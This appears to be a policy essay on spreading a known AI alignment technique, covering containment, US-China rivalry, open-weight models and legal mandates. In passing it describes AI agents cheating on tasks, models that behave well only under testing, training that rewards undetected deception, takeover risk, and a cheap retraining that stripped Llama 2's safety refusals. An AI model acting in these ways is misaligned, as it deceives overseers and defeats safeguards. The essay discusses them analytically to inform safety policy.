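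Aligned AI would do much of the work of containing misaligned systems. It could find and repair security holes before those systems exploited them, help governments notice dangerous projects, and compete for the money and allies that misaligned systems would need. Karnofsky therefore wants cautious developers to deploy their systems quickly once they are confident that the systems are safe. A developer that adopted the alignment technique but then fell far behind would contribute little to containment.

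Containing a hold-out depends on the adopters staying ahead and on defence not being much harder than attack. Suppose adopters control 95 per cent of the world's AI computing power and a hold-out controls the other 5 per cent. The adopters have 19 times as much, but if they have to divide it equally among 100 possible targets while the hold-out's system concentrates on one, the hold-out has about five times the computing power defending that target. Containment is more plausible against a system that has to build up wealth and influence slowly than against one that could release an engineered virus.

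One reader of Karnofsky's essay feared that every company would see itself as the careful one and use this as a reason to race, without knowing when to stop and work on safety. A known technique would make that excuse harder to use, because a company that had not adopted the technique could hardly call itself careful. Another reader doubted that governments were competent enough to monitor the whole world, or even to let companies cooperate without breaking competition law. Karnofsky agreed that better institutions would help but thought they might come too late.

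Containment could also start the conflict it is supposed to prevent. Karnofsky mentions sanctions, cyberattacks and even military strikes against dangerous projects as a last resort. A government might use these against a company in a weak state, but using them against China or the United States would risk nuclear war. The largest hold-outs would therefore have to be persuaded. Karnofsky thinks that even if safe systems took only about 10 per cent more effort than dangerous ones, the situation would still look "pretty nerve-wracking", because so many developers might decline to make it.

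Some developers might not want to be careful. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin, Karnofsky rejected the common view that all AI developers wish they could slow down but feel forced to race. A developer that wants to race won't adopt a technique just because its rivals promise to. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* quotes the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who gave "zero chance" to a coordinated slowdown and named an American as a hold-out: "Elon Musk would never slow down." Musk signed the White House accord a few months later, so the prediction may have been too confident, but the accord did not require anyone to slow down.

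The Hugging Face attack gives some support to the case for containment, since the world recovered from a swarm of misaligned agents. But those agents were trying to cheat on their tasks, and a system trying to take over would be much harder to contain. Until someone settles the question, it would be prudent to aim for adoption by every developer near the frontier and to treat containment as a safeguard against the rest.

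### Why a state might refuse, and why it might accept

Losing a lead may seem worse to a government than to a company, because a government fears for its security as well as its profits. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that anyone who quietly kept going during a pause "could inherit the lead". Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, quotes this passage as describing one of the main obstacles to AI arms control. A state that quietly skipped a slow alignment technique would have the same opportunity.

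The sacrifice might also be unequal. According to Goldstein, the American lead rests mainly on better access to computing power. If the technique added 25 per cent to the computing needed to run a model, an American company could buy more chips and serve as many customers as before. A Chinese company already using every chip it could get would have to serve a fifth fewer requests. Beijing could then see the technique as a second set of export controls, even if its inventors did not intend it that way.

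Distrust of the inventor would strengthen that suspicion. Anthropic called for a slower pace in September. In *Is AI really getting out of control?* (2026), written afterwards for the British think tank Chatham House, Krasodomski took the warning seriously but cautioned against using it to entrench American labs or escalate the rivalry with Beijing. Chinese officials could easily suspect such a motive behind an American alignment technique. They might also fear sabotage. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) points out that a rival could hide a backdoor in jointly developed software. A published method is safer in this respect because each side can write its own code.

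A government that believed in the technique might still doubt that its rival was using it. Rival companies already find this hard to check, and neither state is likely to let the other's inspectors into a military AI project. Nicolas Miailhe, who runs AI Safety Connect, said in an interview in China that as long as one party refuses to be bound, the others have little reason to slow down alone (张 (2026), *米埃勒：AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？*).

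Rival states have reason to adopt an alignment solution because a state that loses control of its AI also loses the AI race. Authoritarian governments have a particular reason to want alignment, because it makes a system obey. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) notes that training from human feedback can teach a model Communist Party ideology as easily as it can teach freedom and equality. A Chinese leader who distrusted American values and companies could still want a method that kept Chinese systems under Chinese control.

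The two governments found one such common interest in November 2024, when, according to Bucknall and colleagues, they agreed to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons in human hands. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding also told Schmidt Sciences, a research funder, that China has a "remarkable safety record" in civil aviation and nuclear power and often leads the world on safety measures there. That suggests a Chinese developer could apply a demanding technique well. It is weaker evidence that one would do so in a race, because safety measures in civil aviation don't carry the risk of losing a war.

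### The gamble of a state that is behind

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that a state somewhat behind its rival can be more dangerous than one that is level with it. In their model, two states compete to deploy a powerful technology, and both gain knowledge over time. Each can deploy a risky version now or wait until it understands the technology better. Winning is worth 0, a disaster is worth −1 to both sides, and losing is worth −e, where e is the enmity between them.

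A simplified calculation shows why a state that is behind might gamble. Assume that it will certainly lose if it waits, so waiting is worth −e. If it rushes, it wins with probability w, causes a disaster with probability d, and otherwise loses. Its expected result is

−d − (1 − w − d)e

Rushing is therefore better when e is greater than d/(w + d). The table assumes that rushing brings a 10 per cent chance of disaster.

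| Chance of winning by rushing | The state rushes if enmity is above |
|---|---|
| 2% | 0.83 |
| 10% | 0.50 |
| 20% | 0.33 |
| 40% | 0.20 |

A state that is far behind has almost no chance of winning even if it cuts corners, so it gives up unless it thinks defeat is nearly as bad as disaster. A state that is closer will cut corners at much lower levels of hostility. In the full model, when rivals are very hostile and the trailing state is fairly capable, the danger falls if that state catches up, because it can then compete without using technology it barely understands. When they are only moderately hostile, the trailing state waits, and the danger rises if it catches up.

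The same calculation shows how much of its chance of winning a state should give up for alignment. Suppose rushing offers a 20 per cent chance of winning and a 10 per cent chance of disaster, and an alignment technique would remove the disaster but lower the chance of winning. At an enmity of 0.5, the state should use the technique as long as its chance of winning stays above 10 per cent. At 0.9, that chance must stay above about 19 per cent. A state that thinks losing is almost as bad as extinction will accept only a technique that barely lowers its chance of winning.

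This makes it uncertain whether holding a rival back improves safety. Measures that put China hopelessly behind might lead it to give up, but measures that kept it six months behind could leave it desperate and still able to compete. Stafford and colleagues warn against using this result as general advice to widen or narrow gaps. In their model, reducing hostility never increases the danger, so they suggest it may be a better policy. The model also assumes that both states can see how much the other knows, which is hardly true of frontier AI.

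### What the two governments have said

Official concern about loss of control is growing in both countries. In September 2026, China's government published the third version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which explicitly names the risk, according to Miailhe's interview with 张. The same month, The Straits Times (2026) reported in *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the dangers Anthropic was warning about.

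On 16 November, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, went further. It warned that an "intelligence explosion" could give AI aims that clash with what people want and even endanger humanity's survival, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, said that no Chinese outlet of such standing had used stronger words about existential risk. But the essay did not call for slowing down, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

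Four days later, President Trump said that he and President Xi Jinping, who had met in Shenzhen, "agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails" for AI. Trump also said of superintelligence that "it may be too super". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent added that the two sides had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions. China's record of the meeting is short and adds little detail, as jacquesthibs notes. Neither government has said the guardrails would cover alignment, so no agreement would yet apply to a known alignment technique, though it would give the talks something specific to discuss.

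Chinese developers have publicly promised less than their American rivals, at least on loss of control. In 2024, 17 companies signed voluntary safety commitments published by a think tank under China's industry ministry. Bucknall and colleagues compare these commitments with the safety frameworks of Western developers. Since then, Chinese companies have moved towards AI that improves itself. Zhipu, the company behind the Z.ai models, wants its next model to be "fully self-training". jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies increasingly believe in human-level AI but not yet in superintelligence. If so, many of them would consider a technique for aligning superintelligence unnecessary, even if it were easy to adopt, and government pressure might matter more than persuasion.

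Goldstein is more sceptical and wrote in June that China had shown interest in safeguards largely to reduce the American advantage. The *Qiushi* essay is some evidence against this, since a party journal has little reason to frighten its own officials just to slow down Americans. Either way, China would give up less by adopting a technique than by agreeing to a pause, which would keep it in second place.

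### Sharing safety methods with a rival

A rival state can read a published paper, but it may need help to use the method well. Experiments by Li, Wichers and colleagues suggest that copying only the final stage of training is not enough. The state that invented the method would then have to decide whether to send engineers, code and test results to its main competitor.

Bucknall and colleagues describe four dangers of cooperation between rival states on AI safety. It could make AI more capable everywhere, help the rival more than oneself, expose national secrets, or give the rival an opportunity for sabotage. They then consider how serious these dangers are in four areas of safety work.

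| Area | Example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Checking how much computing a training run used | Inspectors may learn about secret hardware, or a rival may plant a backdoor that lets it fake compliance |
| Protocols | Agreeing on what counts as an AI incident | States may try to write standards that favour their own companies |
| Infrastructure | Building a shared computing centre for safety research | The same computers can train more capable systems |
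| Evaluations | Testing what a model can do | Methods that bring out a model's best performance can also improve it |

Bucknall and colleagues conclude that verification and protocols are the easier areas for rival states to share. Both would help a known alignment technique spread, because verification would let each side check the other's use of it and protocols would define what full use means. Verification tools can be built in the open, with rewards for anyone who finds a hidden flaw, so that neither side has to trust the other's programmers. Bucknall and colleagues do not assess alignment training as a separate area, but say that states could share techniques that reliably reduce global risk without revealing sensitive information.

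RAND is warier about technical help. It argues that better "seatbelts and brakes" could let Chinese organisations "drive faster and more dangerously". More controllable AI would be more useful to China's armed forces, and if it were only slightly safer, they might put it into weapons too early. Research on the inner workings of models has also occasionally led to more efficient designs, which would help developers who are short of chips. Chinese researchers would probably discover most of this themselves, but RAND thinks a delay of even a few months could matter. It prefers discussions of incident reporting and risk management, where the United States might learn from China.

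A complete solution weakens this argument, since a system that does what its operators intend won't start a war by turning against them. The argument about seatbelts still applies, however, because the solution also makes China a stronger competitor. An American government would have to decide whether it feared a capable, aligned Chinese AI more than an unaligned one. Stafford and colleagues conclude that partial safety improvements can also tempt states to deploy weapons they had been too cautious to use. They suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share a safety method until it reduces the danger substantially, a condition that a known solution would meet.

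The United States has faced this choice with nuclear weapons. Ding's 2024 study compared American decisions about sharing safety technology such as permissive action links, which are locks that keep anyone from detonating a weapon without a code. The United States shared the basic idea of the locks with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s, at the height of the Cold War. From the 1990s, it worked with Russia on more complicated safeguards but withheld the locks from China. It also withheld them from Pakistan around the turn of the century.

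Ding argues that the technology's complexity matters as well as political interest. The early locks were simple enough for Americans to explain without giving away weapon designs. More advanced technology requires experts from both sides to work together, and they need time to build trust. RAND similarly concludes that a lack of earlier contact hindered cooperation with China and Pakistan, even though circumstances otherwise favoured it. American officials also feared that safer weapons would encourage Pakistan's army to keep them on higher alert.

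If an alignment solution resembled the early locks on nuclear weapons, publishing a short paper might be enough. If it depended on hundreds of practical details about training, engineers from rival countries would have to work together, and their governments would need to establish contacts between them in advance. Such contacts have weakened in nuclear security. The United States and China opened a joint centre outside Beijing ten years ago, but official work there has since broken down. The nonprofit NTI still holds talks between experts, most recently in July 2026.

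The leader could also offer knowledge in exchange for restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the lagging state gives up one risky technology and the leader shares other discoveries with it. The pact can sometimes hold without an outside enforcer, because each side gains more by keeping it than by breaking it. The United States might, for example, help Chinese companies apply the alignment technique and share some medical AI if China agreed not to build systems without the technique. The leader would have to value safety more than the part of its lead it gave away.

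### Models that anyone can retrain

A developer that adopts the technique perfectly still cannot control what happens to a model after publishing its weights, the numbers that make it work. Anyone with suitable computers can download them, run the model privately and train it further, which lets them remove whatever the developer put in. According to The Straits Times, Chinese developers promote such open-weight models partly on the grounds that security teams can inspect and modify them for defensive work.

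Removing a safeguard can be very cheap. In 2023, Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish retrained Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model for less than $200, eliminating almost all its refusals of harmful requests. Those refusals protected against misuse, so the retrained model may still have been aligned with its user.

Users could undo a model's alignment by accident. Suppose a company downloads an aligned model and trains it to maximise sales. If the training rewards deception that nobody notices, the model may learn to deceive. Kutasov and colleagues did not expect their own methods to prevent this. A solution that works when developers apply it as the last stage of training might fail when thousands of users train the model further.

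Retraining is a serious problem if one unaligned model is enough for disaster. If 10,000 organisations retrain a model and 99.9 per cent of them preserve its alignment, ten unaligned versions remain. Asking every organisation to adopt the technique would not work, because nobody knows who they all are. The ten versions matter less if aligned systems can contain them. Their owners would probably have far less computing power than the frontier developers, whose newer models could defend against the unaligned versions.

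Open models help rivals reach agreement in one way, because each side can examine what the other releases. An American laboratory can download a Chinese model and look for signs of misalignment by testing it as often as it likes and inspecting its internal activity, without asking permission. It cannot do this with a model that a competitor keeps private. The tests would show whether the published model had been built with care, but not what the Chinese company was using internally.

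Developers could reduce the danger by finding a version of the technique that survives retraining, or by publishing a model's weights only after defenders have had time to prepare. If the leading developers are six months ahead of open models, they have about six months to strengthen defences before others can download a system of similar ability. A government can forbid a company to publish a dangerous model, but it can't retrieve the weights once they are on thousands of private computers.

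## Requiring a known technique by law

A government can get developers to use an alignment technique without persuading all of them that it is worthwhile. If the law requires all competitors to use the technique and punishes those that don't, developers no longer benefit from skipping it. Those that already wanted to use it also no longer have to fear that a rival will skip it.

The two-developer game shows how strong the enforcement must be. Suppose that adopting alone would cut a developer's chance of winning to 20 per cent, and that it puts the danger at 10 per cent. If both developers obey the law, each can expect 0.5. If one secretly skips the technique while its rival obeys, it can expect 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Let d be the chance that inspectors catch it and bar its system from use, which leaves it with nothing. Obeying is then at least as good when

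d ≥ 1 − 0.5/0.72

or about 31 per cent. Even a developer that saw no danger at all would obey if the chance of getting caught were 37.5 per cent. The threat of a ban had to be stronger, at about 56 per cent, when a developer could not count on its rival to adopt the technique too.

Fines would have to be enormous to have the same effect. The cheat in this example gains 0.22 of the prize. If the prize is worth $1 trillion, that is $220 billion, so a smaller fine would not deter cheating even if inspectors were certain to catch it. One bill in Congress, described below, would cap fines at $1 million a day for most violations, or $365 million a year. The power to stop a system therefore matters much more than fines.

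### Four ways to write the rule

Suppose the technique is an extra three-month stage of training that every frontier model needs before anyone inside or outside the company uses the model. Lawmakers could require the extra stage in four ways.

| Form | What the rule demands | What an inspector or court must establish |
|---|---|---|
| Design standard | Every frontier model goes through the named stage of training | That the company ran the whole stage on every model |
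| Performance standard | Every frontier model reliably does what its developer intends | How the model behaves, even when it believes nobody is checking |
| Licence | Nobody uses a frontier model until an examiner accepts its safety case | Whether the company's argument and evidence are sound |
| Liability | A company that carelessly skipped the stage pays for the harm its model does | That the stage would have prevented the harm, and that a careful company would have used it |

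A design standard is the easiest to check, because an inspector needs only training records. The closest bill in Congress is the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to Rep. Ted Lieu's office in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The bill requires this safeguard but no alignment technique.

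Laws that require a specific design become outdated as technology improves. From 1940 until 1983, American rules effectively required cars to have sealed-beam headlights, in which the bulb, reflector and lens form a single unit. The design was good in 1940, but the rules later kept American drivers from using the brighter halogen lamps with replaceable bulbs that European drivers had.

Companies can also fight over which design the standard requires or allows. In 1980, makers of steel electrical conduit recruited about 230 people to join a standards association and vote against a proposal to allow plastic conduit. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. An AI developer could likewise lobby for the technique that suited its own systems. Once the standard was in force, a developer could run the required stage with poor data or undo its effect with further training.

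### Car exhausts and standards that force technology

A performance standard leaves engineers free to find a better method. It can also push an industry to use technology the industry says is not ready, as happened with American car makers.

California first required exhaust controls on the condition that someone show they worked. Under a 1960 law, new cars had to have them once a state board had approved at least two devices. The car makers said they could not fit controls before their 1967 models. In 1964 the board approved four devices from outside firms, and the car makers then fitted their own systems to their 1966 models.

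In January 1969 the US Justice Department sued the four largest car makers and their trade association. It alleged that they had conspired since 1953 to hold back pollution controls, partly by agreeing that none of them would install a device before a common date. The companies settled that autumn without admitting wrongdoing, and accepted a court order not to restrain one another's work on pollution controls.

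Congress set a national performance standard the next year. Cars of the 1975 model year had to emit 90 per cent less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons than 1970 models, by whatever method their makers chose. Ford's Lee Iacocca warned that the law could stop car production. The government granted a one-year delay, but its interim limits were strict enough that most 1975 cars had catalytic converters, which turn the worst pollutants into less harmful gases. Congress later postponed the full cuts to 1980 and 1981 and relaxed the separate limit on nitrogen oxides. The standard therefore got catalytic converters into most cars roughly on time, but the full cuts came five or six years late.

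Inspectors have no instrument that measures alignment the way they could measure car exhaust in grams per mile. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* argues that researchers can learn a lot by attacking a model but can't say when they have tested it enough to call it safe. A government could set a precise limit on misalignment and still be unable to tell which models met it.

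Manufacturers can cheat even exhaust tests. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect an official test and turn on their full pollution controls only then. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides. A misaligned AI model might also behave well only during tests, without anyone at the company intending it. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong post, points out that developers can train only against misbehaviour they detect, which mostly favours models whose misbehaviour is harder to detect. Pressure to pass an official test would add to that problem.

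California's 1960 law suggests a way to combine the two kinds of standard. A legislature could decide in advance that once an expert body certifies an alignment technique, every frontier developer must use it or prove that another method works as well. Lawmakers would not have to guess which technique would work, and companies could not delay the rule by declining to invent one.

### Licences

A licence based on a safety case goes out of date more slowly than a fixed standard, because the company has to make a new argument for each model. It also puts the burden of proof on the company. If an alignment technique were known, an examiner could ask a company that had not used it what it had done instead, and refuse the licence if the answer was poor.

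The assessor must be competent to judge whether a developer has complied. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a regulatory blueprint from OpenAI, argues that a required pre-release assessment would be only as strong as CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. CAISI would need the staff and tools to keep pace with every frontier release. Since there are only about five frontier labs, the institute thinks government assessments could be faster and more independent than those of a private industry built from nothing. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* also recommends that the government start the work, then gradually hand it over to private assessors it has approved.

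Applicants can mislead an examiner by controlling what the examiner sees. Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had deceived American aviation officials about flight-control software on the 737 MAX. Two of the planes had crashed after the software pushed their noses down, killing 346 people. Aviation has some of the world's most experienced safety regulators, and AI agencies would start with much less expertise.

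### Liability and the tugs without radios

Courts can hold a company liable without a list of approved techniques. After an accident, a court decides whether a reasonably careful company would have taken a given precaution. The best-known American case on that question involved an industry that had been slow to adopt an inexpensive precaution.

In March 1928, the tugs *Montrose* and *T.J. Hooper* were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale hit, and each lost a barge off the New Jersey coast. The weather bureau broadcast forecasts twice a day. Four other tows had sheltered behind the Delaware Breakwater, and those of their masters who testified said a forecast had influenced their decision. The masters of the two tugs had private radio sets that didn't work, which the tugs' owner had neither supplied nor checked.

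The tugs' owner had not provided radios, but could point out that only one competing line did. In *The T.J. Hooper*, Judge Learned Hand (1932) rejected this defence, writing that a whole industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices" and could not set its own standard of care. An adequate radio cost little, was reasonably reliable, and would have brought a warning in time, so the court held the tugs liable.

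The same reasoning would apply well to an alignment technique that was cheap, public and effective. AI companies could not defend themselves by showing that no rival used it. The argument would be stronger if one rival did use it, because Hand wrote that when some had thought a device necessary, a court could at least say they were right.

In a 1947 case about another barge, Hand expressed the general test as a formula. A company is careless if

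B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the accident it would prevent, and L is the loss. Suppose the technique costs $2 billion and lowers the chance of a $500 billion disaster by one percentage point. The expected saving is $5 billion, so skipping the technique would be careless.

The formula might not change what the company does. If its assets are worth $100 billion, it can't pay more than that, and the technique reduces its expected bill by only $1 billion. It would save money by skipping the technique and risking bankruptcy. Compulsory insurance could narrow the gap between the damages and what the company can pay, but no insurer could cover human extinction, and no court would exist afterward to enforce a claim.

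Liability adjusts to new technology without new legislation, but slowly. More than four years passed between the loss of the barges and Hand's 1932 decision, long enough for AI developers to release several generations of models. Companies can weaken the effect of liability by putting risky work into a subsidiary with few assets, or by settling cases before a judge sets a precedent. Victims would also have to prove that the technique would have prevented the harm. In Hand's case, the two masters helped settle that question by testifying that they would have sought shelter if they had heard the evening forecast, but an AI company's engineers might not be so candid.

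### What the law already demands

The European Union has the strongest rules in force. Its AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Providers must test these models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act does not require a particular alignment technique.

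A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how to comply with the EU AI Act. Its safety chapter lists loss of control among four risks that every signatory must examine. Signatories must also apply appropriate safeguards throughout a model's life. The chapter gives examples, such as filtering training data or training a model to behave differently, but each company can choose which safeguards to use. Signing is voluntary. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. A company that does not sign has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

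Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can evaluate a model, ask for measures to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model or remove it from the market, and fine the provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If the Commission found a model misaligned, it could press the provider to fix it, and a provider that rejected a known solution would need a convincing alternative. No case has yet settled whether the Commission could insist on a particular method. The Act applies mainly to models on the European market, so it may not cover one that a company uses only for its own research.

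California's SB 53 relies on disclosure. The most advanced developers must publish safety frameworks, share their assessments of catastrophic risk and report critical incidents. According to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the law took effect on 1 January 2026, after the governor vetoed a stricter bill in 2024. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) explains that the state trusts companies to design their own precautions while public bodies check what the companies say. Ziosi and colleagues hope this approach will produce the evidence needed for later, stricter rules.

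SB 53 could still help spread a known technique. According to the California Legislature's summary of the bill, a framework must describe how the company approaches national standards. If an alignment method became a national standard, the company would have to address it, but could explain why it had decided against using it. If the company wrote the technique into its framework, it would have to follow the framework or risk a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. This gives some legal force to otherwise voluntary policies, though the company can change the framework if it publishes its reasons.

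The California Legislature recognised that disclosure has limits, writing in the findings of *California SB 53* (2025) that collective safety would depend partly on the developers themselves.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar. The version the legislature first passed would have banned developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. If a cheap alignment solution were available, a regulator could have argued that any frontier model without it posed such a risk. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this ban and brought the act close to California's law. Illinois has since passed a similar law. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) supports this approach on the grounds that AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

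### The proposals in Congress

The federal proposals of late 2026 go further, but none had become law by 4 December, when *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared the three main ones. The table also includes a draft that Anthropic had been circulating, which Politico published in October. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026) describes the draft.

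| Proposal | Who examines the models | Power to stop a model | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as revised | Independent organisations | Government can block dangerous models | Revised by Rep. Lori Trahan, without its former Republican co-leader |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | No release without approval | Introduced by Sen. Adam Schiff on 3 December |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Commerce Secretary can block release | Discussion draft by two Democrats and a Republican |
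| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators, who need no licence | Government must first show a court an imminent catastrophic risk | Leaked; Anthropic has promised to rewrite part of it |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to letting the government require a known technique. Models would have to meet government safety standards before internal use and before release. CAISI could limit how fast a company's models improve and make it maintain "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". An agency with these powers could probably write an alignment technique into its standards. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, so victims might not have to argue about what a careful company would have done.

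The draft's main weakness is its timetable. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would start only after 18 months. If developers release a new generation of models every six months, three generations would appear before the standards applied.

The FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes the July version, under which outside organisations would judge whether the largest developers had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. The risk would be acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweighed it. A company could pass this test without using a known technique. Suppose a model brings $10 billion in benefits and $6 billion in expected catastrophic harm, and a $1 billion technique would remove the harm. The model passes without the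 technique because its benefits exceed the expected harm, although society would gain $9 billion with the technique and only $4 billion without it. Under Hand's formula, which compares the technique's cost with the harm it prevents, the company would be negligent for skipping it.

Under the July version of the bill, an emergency order had to state what the developer must do to have it lifted, so the Secretary could have made use of a known technique a condition. However, the bill covered only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it let officials raise that threshold but not lower it. More dangerous models would therefore escape the law as algorithms improved.

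Support for federal rules has grown quickly. In June, Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte were still proposing to suspend state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Now none of the three main bills would override stronger state laws. Rep. Sara Jacobs's office describes the SAFE AI Act as "a floor – not a ceiling" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

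Passing any of them will be harder. By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will expire and have to be reintroduced. They will also need the signature of a president whose administration, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, has focused on winning the AI race and removing rules it considers burdensome. Meanwhile, the White House is relying on its voluntary accord, and the companies have until 31 December to hire outside auditors, according to Stan (2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

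### Would the law fix the wrong method in place?

Many people who want AI regulation oppose technical rules. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, said in a statement published by Capitol Releases that trying to write perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work". King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, praised the FRONTIER Act for licensing independent assessors instead of putting detailed standards into law.

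The objection was made about a world in which nobody has a complete alignment technique, and it is persuasive there. A law requiring the best method of 2022 would have committed developers to training from human feedback, which can teach a model to flatter. The objection is weaker if a technique works, but it still applies, because somebody may find a cheaper technique or the known one may stop working on a new kind of AI.

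Lawmakers can reduce this danger by accepting any method that is at least as good and by making the rule expire unless they renew it. However, an exception for equally good methods brings back the measurement problem, since a company would have an incentive to present a cheaper, weaker method as equal. It would be safer to require the known technique until the company proves that its alternative is at least as good. That would somewhat delay better methods, but such a delay is much less dangerous than a period in which a company doesn't use a technique that already works.

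### Would developers move abroad?

A developer might avoid a national law by moving to a country without one. Lawmakers can make this less attractive by applying the law to products sold in their country as well as to companies based there. California's exhaust rules applied to every new car sold in the state, whether it came from Detroit or Japan, and the EU's AI Act covers foreign companies that offer their models there.

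Some companies will give up part of a market rather than comply. In 2024 Meta withheld image-capable models from the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation. But a company that refused to use an alignment technique required in both America and Europe would lose most of its richest customers. It would also have to find enough chips, electricity and skilled staff elsewhere.

Sales rules do much less to stop a company that wants an unaligned system for its own research, since it could train and use the system abroad and sell only aligned products at home. To prevent this, governments would have to regulate internal use too, as the SAFE AI Act would, and control where advanced chips go. A national law could not bind a rival state, but it would still help by binding every domestic competitor.

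### How a weak rule can make AI less safe

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows mathematically that a safety rule can reduce safety if it applies to the wrong company. In the paper's model, a general developer builds an AI system and a specialist adapts it for a particular use, such as in hospitals. Both companies can work on the system's safety, customers pay more for a safer product, and the two companies share the revenue.

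In the simplest version, the general developer raises safety to a level b₀ and the specialist raises it further to b₁. If they share the revenue equally, they earn

general developer: ½rb₁ − c₀b₀²

specialist: ½rb₁ − c₁(b₁ − b₀)²

where r is the revenue from each unit of safety, and c₀ and c₁ set the cost of safety work. The squares mean that each further improvement costs more than the last. The table gives the result for r = 2 and c₀ = c₁ = 1.

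| Rule | Safety added by general developer | Safety added by specialist | Final safety | Earnings (general developer, specialist) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.75, 0.75 |
| Specialist must reach 0.9 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90, 0.09 |
| General developer must reach 0.55, specialist 1.1 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.10 | 0.80, 0.80 |

Without a rule, the general developer works on safety because the final product would otherwise be less safe and bring in less money. A rule that binds only the specialist removes this reason. The general developer can skip safety work, knowing that the specialist must raise the product's safety to 0.9 anyway. The general developer saves money, the specialist does nearly twice as much work for almost no profit, and the product ends up less safe than before the rule.

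A stronger rule for both companies has the opposite effect. Each had been doing too little safety work because it paid the full cost but received only half of the revenue. When the law makes both do more, both earn more, though neither would have done so first on its own. Laufer and colleagues found the same pattern in a more complex example with three specialists and a separate measure of performance. A rule for the specialists alone reduced safety in two of the three fields.

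This is a good argument for placing an alignment mandate on the companies that train frontier models, as well as on the hospitals and banks that adapt them. It isn't an argument against mandates in general, and the European, Californian and New York laws already apply to those companies. The model behind the argument leaves out competition between general developers, so it can't show whether a rule would slow a race between them.

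### Why companies may not be able to agree by themselves

If developers all wanted to use the technique, they might prefer to make a private agreement rather than wait for Congress, but American competition law could prevent this. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most such agreements, but automatically treat some kinds as illegal, including agreements between competitors to limit output.

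Felstead (2026) argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a joint pause in AI development could be among the agreements antitrust law forbids, because it takes the form of a promise by competitors to stop making products. Courts might not accept safety as a justification. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's claim that competitive bidding would endanger the public, calling the argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Companies that misjudge whether an agreement is legal face years of lawsuits and triple damages.

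The features that would make an agreement reliable also increase the legal risk. A firm commitment, a duty to notify rivals, inspections and penalties for cheating all help prove that the companies made an agreement. Felstead considers it safer for each company to sign a separate contract with the same auditor, but even then one company's failed test could hold back another company's product.

Agreeing to use an alignment technique restricts competition less than agreeing to pause, since the companies could keep developing and selling models. A court would probably weigh the agreement's benefits instead of condemning it automatically. But if the technique took three months and the companies promised to release nothing without it, they would be agreeing to make customers wait, and a cautious lawyer might advise against the agreement. Each company may lawfully adopt the technique on its own,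 but this doesn't help a developer that needs assurance that its rivals will do the same.

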